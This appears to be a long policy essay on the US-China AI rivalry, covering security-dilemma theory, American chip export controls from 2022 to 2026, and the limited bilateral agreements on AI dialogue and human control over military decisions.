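Another objection, which Jervis considered for the Cold War, is that domestic politics drives each government and neither is really reacting to the other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives American examples that could support this. It quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China", and it argues that party leaders describe AI as a contest for national survival and then cut back any restraint that might slow companies down. In China, provinces seeking money and chip makers seeking customers would gain from the rivalry whatever Washington did. If the objection is right, restraint by either government would not lead the other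 to hold back.

The timing of China's countermeasures is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Beijing answered new American measures within days, suspended its own when Washington suspended some of its own, and chose restrictions that would hurt American buyers. A government concerned only with domestic politics would not have matched Washington's timing so closely. The objection is more convincing on spending. China's drive to use AI throughout its economy and the American boom in data centres both have strong commercial causes, and either could have happened without the other.

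Domestic politics can also make a security dilemma worse by reducing the fear needed to start a race, so the two explanations can both be right. Jervis noted that cautious states find it especially hard to cooperate when an arms industry makes weapons attractive for their own sake. In the worked example, suppose that lobbying by companies and their allies in government makes racing worth an extra half point, whatever the other side does. The government must then be 75 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, up from 50 per cent. It will race if it thinks the chance of facing an expansionist is above about 6 per cent, down from 37.5 per cent.

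### The risk of excusing an aggressor

Critics of the mutual escalation account worry most that it will lead a government to conciliate a rival that cannot be conciliated. Jervis raised this danger himself. He noted that British leaders, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War, tended to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany that accepted the existing order, but with Hitler's Germany it "helped destroy Europe". An American critic can cite Taiwan and Xinjiang as reasons not to treat Beijing as merely frightened, and a Chinese critic can cite the American officials who spoke openly of slowing China down.

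Two states can be caught in a spiral even if one is morally worse, because a repressive government can still be afraid. Someone who accepts this account can still hold governments responsible for particular acts, condemn the detentions in Xinjiang or a ban that shuts down a foreign car factory, and think that one side overreacted more often.

In the worked example, a government that restrains itself against an expansionist gets 1, when it could have had 2 by racing. A government that races against a security-seeker gets 3 at first and 2 once the other side responds, when it could have kept 4. With these values, needless racing eventually does a government more harm than misplaced trust. People who think that losing the AI race would be irreversible can reasonably reject these values, but their case then rests on that forecast about AI rather than on China's character.

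Jervis looked for policies that would be safe under either diagnosis. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to decide in advance what its rival is like. It can wait for the rival to move and does not have to match every increase in the rival's strength. Stockpiles of minerals and secure computer systems make restraint less risky in this way, without threatening anyone much.

A state can also be expansionist on one issue and security-seeking on another, which fits the record better than giving each rival a single motive. China may be dissatisfied over Taiwan and frightened over chips, and the United States may want only safety from Chinese weapons but primacy in technology. If so, a threat to Taiwan is weak evidence about why Beijing wants its own AI chips. But Chinese planners who expected American sanctions in a war over the island would want those chips both out of ambition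 over Taiwan and out of fear of being cut off.

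## What each account implies for export controls

American officials changed the rules on selling AI chips to China at least nine times between October 2022 and November 2026. At first they cited concerns about weapons and surveillance. By 2026 they cited American leadership in AI as a reason both to withhold chips and to sell them. An account of who started the rivalry usually implies a particular chip policy only when combined with a further premise about the present.

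### The largest possible lead

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) announced the new approach on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. Until then, the United States had kept what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. As American chips improved, China could buy better ones, and the US lead stayed about the same. For advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The simplest way to get that is to fix a limit on the chips China can buy and keep it there while the best chips get faster.

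Sullivan also saw export controls as a way to hurt an adversary. He said restrictions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to carry on the work of his AI commission, that the United States faced a competitor determined to overtake it and willing to spend almost without limit. He said he was giving up the sliding scale because advanced chips were foundational and the strategic environment had changed, but he named no particular Chinese act that had made the old lead unsafe.

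The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of 7 October, required a licence to export any chip that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip's score was the number of trillions of operations it could perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handled. Officials set these limits just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

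Officials also said the controls had to cover all of China, not just a list of military buyers, because earlier controls generally applied only when an exporter knew that goods would serve a prohibited purpose, and military-civil fusion made that harder to know. The same rule restricted equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make them. Officials took public comments only afterwards, saying the need was urgent.

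The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) read the speech and the rule together and called the approach "technology containment". On the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) traced American strategy that autumn to a "Cold War mentality". The speech was about staying ahead and the rule was about weapons, so critics could call one of the two reasons a pretext. But under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, national security requires leadership in science and technology, so an official applying the law doesn't have to choose between the two aims.

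The rule cannot have been a response to the chatbot boom, because OpenAI released ChatGPT almost eight weeks later, on 30 November 2022. According to Transformer, some of the officials behind the rule were already worried about AGI, but its text is about supercomputers, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. The argument that chip controls would help America win a race to build the best models became common only later.

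### Limits and ways round them

Nvidia kept selling to China by designing chips that fell just outside the limits. Its A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was a similar version of the much faster H100. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more. It also restricted weaker chips that had high computing power per square millimetre, because a buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them.

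The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, both of which had offered ways around the first rule. In the same document, the bureau replied to objections that people still make. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American firms, and the bureau said it shared the concern about acting alone. Others had wanted more notice, and the bureau answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

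In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. By then, export limits covered most of what Nvidia sold.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
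| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025; licences available from July 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Refused by default until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 40,000 | 1,800 | Refused by default |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last large measure applied to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before Donald Trump took office, revised the chip controls and added the first control on model weights, covering certain advanced closed-weight models. Its stated purpose, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies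 that accepted security conditions. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Most other countries, including Poland, India and Switzerland, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over several years, though trusted companies had ways to get more.

No account of how the rivalry began involves Poland or Switzerland. The case for capping chip exports to them was that the chips could be passed on to China, or that Chinese companies could rent computing power there. Believing that China started the rivalry does not by itself justify limiting a NATO ally's access to chips, and the allies complained. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule would have taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes this to protests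 from industry and American partners. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock it could not sell. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the administration quietly reversed the ban three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China.

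That December Trump said he would let China buy the H200. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it Nvidia's second-best AI chip, so in five months the administration had moved from the fourth-best chip to the second-best. The government's share rose to 25 per cent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made the change official on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips scoring under 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. The bureau justified this by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", much the same reason Sullivan had given for holding chips back. An exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and may not ship China more than half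 as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Because the new policy covered only buyers inside China, a Chinese company could, on paper, get an H200 more easily for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

### Rules and bills in December 2026

Washington moved back towards export restrictions in November 2026, and the timing had more to do with a scandal than with anything Beijing had done. American authorities suspect a businesswoman with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of spying for China. She had been an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle the chips to China, which it denies. The Republican speaker of the House saw a growing consensus for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's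 access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the Commerce Department's 16 November rule the first policy response to the affair.

The rule took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the computing power DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. According to Morrison Foerster, sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American companies there, and the bureau formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

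On the day the rule took effect, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the government's licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so the records don't show how many chips arrived.

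Congress is now close to writing limits into law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three measures:

- Under the AI Overwatch Act, companies could not sell chips of Blackwell's class to China for at least 18 months. The H200 would remain subject to case-by-case review, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
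- Under the Chip Security Act, companies would have to track advanced chips to prevent smuggling.
- The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, explains that its sponsors want the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions.

A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had got Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

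### Lasting denial and repeal

People who hold the American defensive account usually want lasting export controls. If China's ambition did not depend on American actions, American restraint will not end it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, welcomed the November rule, saying the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026)).

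Export controls follow from this account only if the threat from China depends on its having large numbers of chips. An army does not need many. The Chinese military's published AI contracts are small, and a defence laboratory can do a lot with a few hundred chips, which smugglers can supply. Controls can realistically deny China the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train leading models and run them for millions of customers. Defenders of the controls therefore have to argue that a leading Chinese model, or a richer Chinese AI industry, would itself be a threat. In 2022 this was mostly a forecast. The argument is more convincing now that commercial models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit serious software flaws, but it would be just as strong if Washington had started the rivalry, because it depends on what AI can do.

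Those who accept the Chinese defensive account want repeal. If American sanctions forced China into self-reliance, lifting them should remove the reason for it. Events in 2025 came closest to testing this. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, Chinese regulators steered large companies away from Nvidia's chips. Beijing wanted the restrictions lifted, but it also wanted its companies to stop needing the restricted goods. That is reasonable for a government that has seen Washington change its policy three times in a year, but it means repeal would not bring back the market of 2018.

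There is still a narrower case for repealing the controls. Chinese chip makers gained many of their customers because of the controls, and competition from Nvidia might slow them down if Beijing allowed it. But whether Beijing would allow it depends on its current plans.

### Suspicion and reciprocal limits

Under an opportunistic account, whoever profits from the dispute is suspect. That means Nvidia, Anthropic, Huawei and, since 2025, the US government, which takes a cut of the sales it allows. A 25 per cent payment does not make a dangerous chip safe, so the arrangement makes sense only if the chips were not very dangerous or if the money mattered more than the danger.

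Suspicion supports procedures such as publishing licence records, as the House committee did, and keeping revenue out of licensing decisions, but it doesn't help decide whether to sell the H200. If Huang's conduct turned out to be blameless, the case for the November rule would be no stronger or weaker, because Chinese companies would still be renting computing power in Malaysia.

People who see the rivalry as mutual escalation favour narrow export controls, with each side limiting its own in exchange for limits by the other. Washington might promise to restrict only chips above a stated performance score, raise that score on a schedule and stop adding countries to its controls. In return, Beijing might make its mineral export licences routine. The October 2025 truce is a small example of such an exchange.

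Reciprocal limits would be difficult because Washington has already called its controls narrow and then widened them. In October 2022 Sullivan described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning tight protection for a few technologies. The bureau widened the rules in 2023, 2024 and 2026, each time for a technical reason, such as a chip designed to stay under the limit, a subsidiary abroad or a rented data centre. Any narrow rule invites workarounds, and closing them widens the rule, which looks to Beijing like a plan to restrict everything. Reciprocal limits would therefore require Washington to tolerate some leakage, which the politicians who demanded the November rule were unwilling to do.

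Someone can also believe the rivalry was avoidable and still support controls now. Even if calmer officials in 2017 and a narrower rule in 2022 would have kept the two countries ordinary competitors, the Chinese army buys from AI companies today, and leading models can break into computers. Repealing the controls would not restore the trust that existed before them, and it might give more computing power to a government that has since become more suspicious.

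### Two uses of the race narrative

Nvidia and Anthropic both tell American officials that the United States is in a contest with China and must win it, but they disagree about what winning means.

For Huang and David Sacks, leading in AI means having the world's developers build on American chips and software. Programmers who learn Nvidia's tools tend to keep using them. In their view, America therefore wins by selling to Chinese laboratories, because those that buy from Nvidia do not help Huawei improve its alternative. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and called export controls "a failure".

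Anthropic thinks leading in AI means having the most powerful models first. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei predicted that building an AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and might happen by 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, he wrote, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems, at least for a while, and could use that time to secure a lasting advantage. That April, Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Diffusion Rule and lower the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a licence. It mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales", but both smuggling cases were real, though small.

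Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, has taken the argument for denial further. He told a House committee that selling China leading chips was "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets" (Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026)). Sacks could reply that Chinese companies did build their AI on American chips, whereas the Soviet Union was never going to build its space programme on American rockets.

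Nvidia and Anthropic accept roughly the same account of how the rivalry began, so that account cannot settle their disagreement over export controls. It would help more to know whether Nvidia's sales in China replace Huawei's or add to them. Huawei has sold about as many AI chips as it can make, so each H200 sold in China mostly adds to the country's supply. That favours Anthropic's position for as long as Huawei's factories limit its sales. If Huawei could make as many chips as it liked, each H200 might replace a Huawei sale.

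### What the controls have done

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in spring 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's total, and Chinese owners of restricted chips have reason to hide them.

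Huawei's output is the main limit on how fast China can make up the difference. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His bureau later approved more than four times as many foreign chips for China, 879,000 in six months. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Some of the silicon in Huawei's earlier chips came from TSMC, which made more than two million pieces, by CSIS's estimate, for a company that was secretly buying for Huawei. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips.

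Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is among the strongest defenders of this record. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that American controls on foreign suppliers had worked, and that only restrictions covering the whole of China would stop it improving its chipmaking. He estimated separately that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. The estimate depends on Huawei's published plans and on guesses about its factories.

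Restricted chips also reach China illegally. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia products reached China in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales there.

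The gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk much more than the gap in computing power. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 9.3 per cent in January 2024, 1.7 per cent in February 2025 and 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Users' preferences are a rough measure of quality and a poor guide to how models do on long, difficult tasks. DeepSeek's R1 is also weaker evidence against the controls than it seemed in January 2025, because the company trained it on H800 chips that were legal to buy until October 2023, and the rule meant to stop such purchases came too late to affect it.

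Chinese developers complain of chip shortages, as DeepSeek's founder did in 2024. His company's researchers wrote in late 2025 that their V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading closed models because they had used less computing power to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. These statements deserve some weight because admitting weakness hurts a company trying to attract customers and investors, although chip shortages are also a convenient excuse for a laboratory that has fallen behind.

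China, however, has built up its own chip industry quickly. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports a projection that domestic suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

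### One set of figures, three readings

| Evidence | As success | As failure | As provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | China cannot replace what it lost | Huawei is still growing after six years of sanctions | Huawei had few buyers for AI chips until Washington removed Nvidia |
| The American lead on the chatbot ranking fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent | China has more engineers and still has not overtaken | The lead should have grown | Scarcity taught Chinese laboratories to be thrifty |
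| Domestic suppliers may take half of China's AI chip market in 2026 | Chinese companies are settling for worse chips | Nvidia has lost customers and Washington has lost leverage | The controls created the market |
| Smugglers brought in perhaps 140,000 chips in 2024 | That is a fraction of Chinese demand | The ban leaks | Washington reacts by restricting more countries |

Many readers also favor the same policy whatever the evidence shows. McGuire considers the controls effective and wants more of them. The chairmen of two House committees saw Chinese advances as a sign of gaps in the controls and also wanted more, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). Huang cites Chinese strength as proof that the controls failed, but if China were weak, he could say that it was no threat and that Nvidia might as well sell to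 it.

Every reading relies on a guess about what would have happened without the controls, but the readings do make different predictions. If the controls are working, the gap between models should widen as the chips that Chinese laboratories bought before 2023 wear out or become outdated, and Huawei's output should stay a few per cent of Nvidia's. If they have failed, Chinese factories should catch up by the end of the decade. If they have mainly provoked China, its spending on chips should jump after each American measure. The record on this is mixed, because the state's chip fund grew quickly after 2022 but had already grown between 2014 and 2019. In April 2026, three and a half years after the first rule, a House committee approved a bill that would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how well the controls work (AIP, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act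 of 2026*, 2026).

### What a policy needs besides an origin narrative

A decision about chip controls depends on what China intends now, how much the controls reduce the danger, what they cost and how much is at stake. A rough calculation shows how these beliefs interact. Let *p* be the chance that China would use a stronger AI industry to do serious harm, *r* the share of that danger that the controls remove, *L* the size of the harm, *c* the commercial cost of the controls and *e* the harm from the escalation they cause. The controls are worth having if

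*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *e*

An origin narrative affects *p*, because a government that acted from ambition may be more dangerous than one that acted from fear. It also affects *e*, because a frightened government is more likely to react badly to controls. It does not affect *r*, *c* or *L*. The table uses invented numbers, with *L* at 1,000 and *c* at 4.

| Person | *p* | *r* | Benefit | *c* + *e* | Conclusion |
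|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames Beijing, thinks the controls work | 10% | 10% | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Keep them |
| Blames Beijing, thinks they leak | 10% | 5% | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Sell |
| Blames Washington, thinks they work moderately | 5% | 10% | 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Sell |
| Blames Washington, thinks they work well | 5% | 20% | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Keep them |

With these numbers, each origin narrative is compatible with either policy, and a change of view about effectiveness is enough to reverse the conclusion.

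Evidence about intentions has to be recent. An American official trying to predict what Beijing would do with a million H200s can learn more from its current contracts with AI companies, its preparations over Taiwan and its conduct in the minerals talks than from its 2017 plan.

The costs of export controls are easier to measure than the danger they are meant to reduce. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value when Washington restricted sales to their Chinese customers, and did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for it. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. These sums are large for the companies, but someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power will consider them small.

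Beliefs about the stakes can outweigh everything else. If the winner of an AI race would permanently dominate the loser, making *L* 10,000, all four people in the table would keep the controls, and even a leaky ban would be justified. But *e* would not stay at 3 or 5, because a Chinese government that believed the same thing would have more reason to move against Taiwan, the danger that Triolo described.

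## What each account implies for cooperation

Washington can restrict chip sales on its own, but a limit on AI that binds both countries needs Beijing's agreement. The accounts of the rivalry differ on whether such an agreement is possible and whether either side would keep it. So far the two governments have exchanged promises about human control and agreed to warn each other of incidents, but nothing they have published would stop a company or an army from doing what it wants with AI.

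### What the governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said that its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions. Neither side made any commitments, and they held no second round while Biden was in office.

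The United States and China found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution in the General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries develop their own AI. Neither resolution is binding or covers military uses.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the sentence. This had been American policy since 2022, so the change was that China joined it. The two presidents did not define human control or provide for inspections, and the sentence doesn't cover what happens before the decision. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system that analyses radar data still makes the decision. The promise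 does have some value as a commitment against automating the decision itself. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think that weaker nuclear states that are losing ground might be tempted to copy it. China agreed to the sentence four months after it suspended arms control talks with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

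In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The Chinese plan invited governments to work through the United Nations, share open-source models and develop common safety standards. It was addressed to all countries, set no deadlines and made no commitments that another government could hold China to. A year later, according to Asia Times (2026), China used the same conference to form AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South.

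Talks between Washington and Beijing resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists in both countries were cautious. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the leaders could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed whether the new channels would deliver results. The talks before Xi's visit to Washington that September were to be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*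 (2026). That left a gap of more than two years after the Geneva talks.

### Two texts of the September agreement

The United States and China published separate versions of their September 2026 agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published a day later, gives China's list of outcomes. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the passages on AI side by side.

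| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agree "on the establishment of" an AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

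The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News reported, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless while everyone knows that the Trump administration means AI in general by the term. It could become awkward if a later government took "SI incidents" to mean only accidents with machines far smarter than people, because a channel limited to those would leave out most of what can go wrong now.

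Neither government defined "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That would leave each government to decide whether, for example, a model that broke into a foreign hospital's computers was a threat or merely a crime. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which rules out the kind of organisation Li Qiang had proposed.

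Both versions commit the governments to meet and to set up a means of communication, but not to report anything. The American and Chinese armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but set no date.

### Shenzhen

The most ambitious promise is also the least well documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side on AI, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that people must stay involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the promise. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the other, AI must not act alone in "major military actions". The wider version would cover the anti-missile guns in both navies that fire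 by themselves because no sailor could react in time. The narrower one would not, but Bessent did not say what counts as a major action.

The Chinese account of the meeting, published by Xinhua, does not include a promise about military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but in 2024 both governments published the same sentence, and this time only the US described an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

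On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin endorsed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration, as described in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), also covered dialogue on nuclear risks but not technology. Neither Xinhua's nor AsiaOne's report on the Shenzhen summit mentioned the AI dialogue session that was due that month.

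### Each side names the other as the obstacle

In Geneva, each delegation blamed the other, with the Americans speaking about Chinese misuse and the Chinese about American restrictions. The pattern was the same before the September summit. Trump argued that stricter rules at home would let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry blamed "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for disrupting global governance. Neither government had to refuse cooperation, because each could say that it was willing and the other was not.

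AI agreements led by other governments provide some evidence about who holds back from cooperation. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed guidelines on military AI in Seoul, but China did not. In February 2025 China was among some 60 signatories of a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris, which the United States refused to sign. Each government stayed out of the agreement that touched what it most wanted to protect. Beijing wanted to preserve the freedom of its armed forces, and the Trump administration wanted to preserve that of American companies.

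Bessent tried to separate cooperation from competition. In a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. In an interview after Shenzhen, he argued that the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

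The separation works for a promise about who launches an attack, because neither army gives up computing power by making it. It works less well for testing. A good test of whether a model can find software flaws also measures how strong the model is, so a laboratory that shares its results reveals that strength to its rival. Officials can exchange the testing methods and keep the results private, which is all that Bessent proposed.

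Chinese officials complain, as they did in Geneva, that export controls undercut talks. They had more reason to complain in November 2026, when Washington tightened the chip rules three days before Trump met Xi. But Beijing went ahead with the meeting and, by Bessent's account, agreed to something new there. In practice, it has objected to the controls without making their removal a condition for talking about safety. The controls may still limit how far the talks can go, because a government that suspects the other side of trying to cripple its AI industry is unlikely to let that side inspect its data centres.

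Some Americans, including Dodge and Hochberg, fear that talks give China time. Talks could have done so only by causing Washington to slow down, and they have not. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sales of H20 and H200 chips did give China more computing power, but they came from trade policy and Nvidia's lobbying, not talks on AI safety. The fear is more reasonable when applied to a future agreement that limits what American companies may build.

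Chinese commentators make the same argument in reverse. According to Asia Times, state media and others in China said that Washington wanted AI talks because it was afraid of losing its lead. So some people in both countries see the other side's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Anyone who believes this will conclude that it is better to bargain later, when the rival is weaker still.

### What the accounts predict

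The record since 2023 is long enough to roughly check what each account of who started the rivalry implies about how cooperation should go.

| Account | What it predicts about cooperation | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| American defensive | China will talk in order to gain time, and avoid limits that others can check | China has accepted no such limit, but neither has the United States |
| Chinese defensive | Washington will keep up its restrictions during talks, and Beijing will cooperate once they end | The first half is right. Beijing has also cooperated a little without waiting |
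| Opportunistic | Leaders will announce agreements that cost their companies and agencies nothing | Right about the agreements, wrong about some companies |
| Mutual escalation | Small reassurances will lead to larger ones, unless a precaution alarms one side | The promises grew during 2026 despite new chip rules, but all were cheap |

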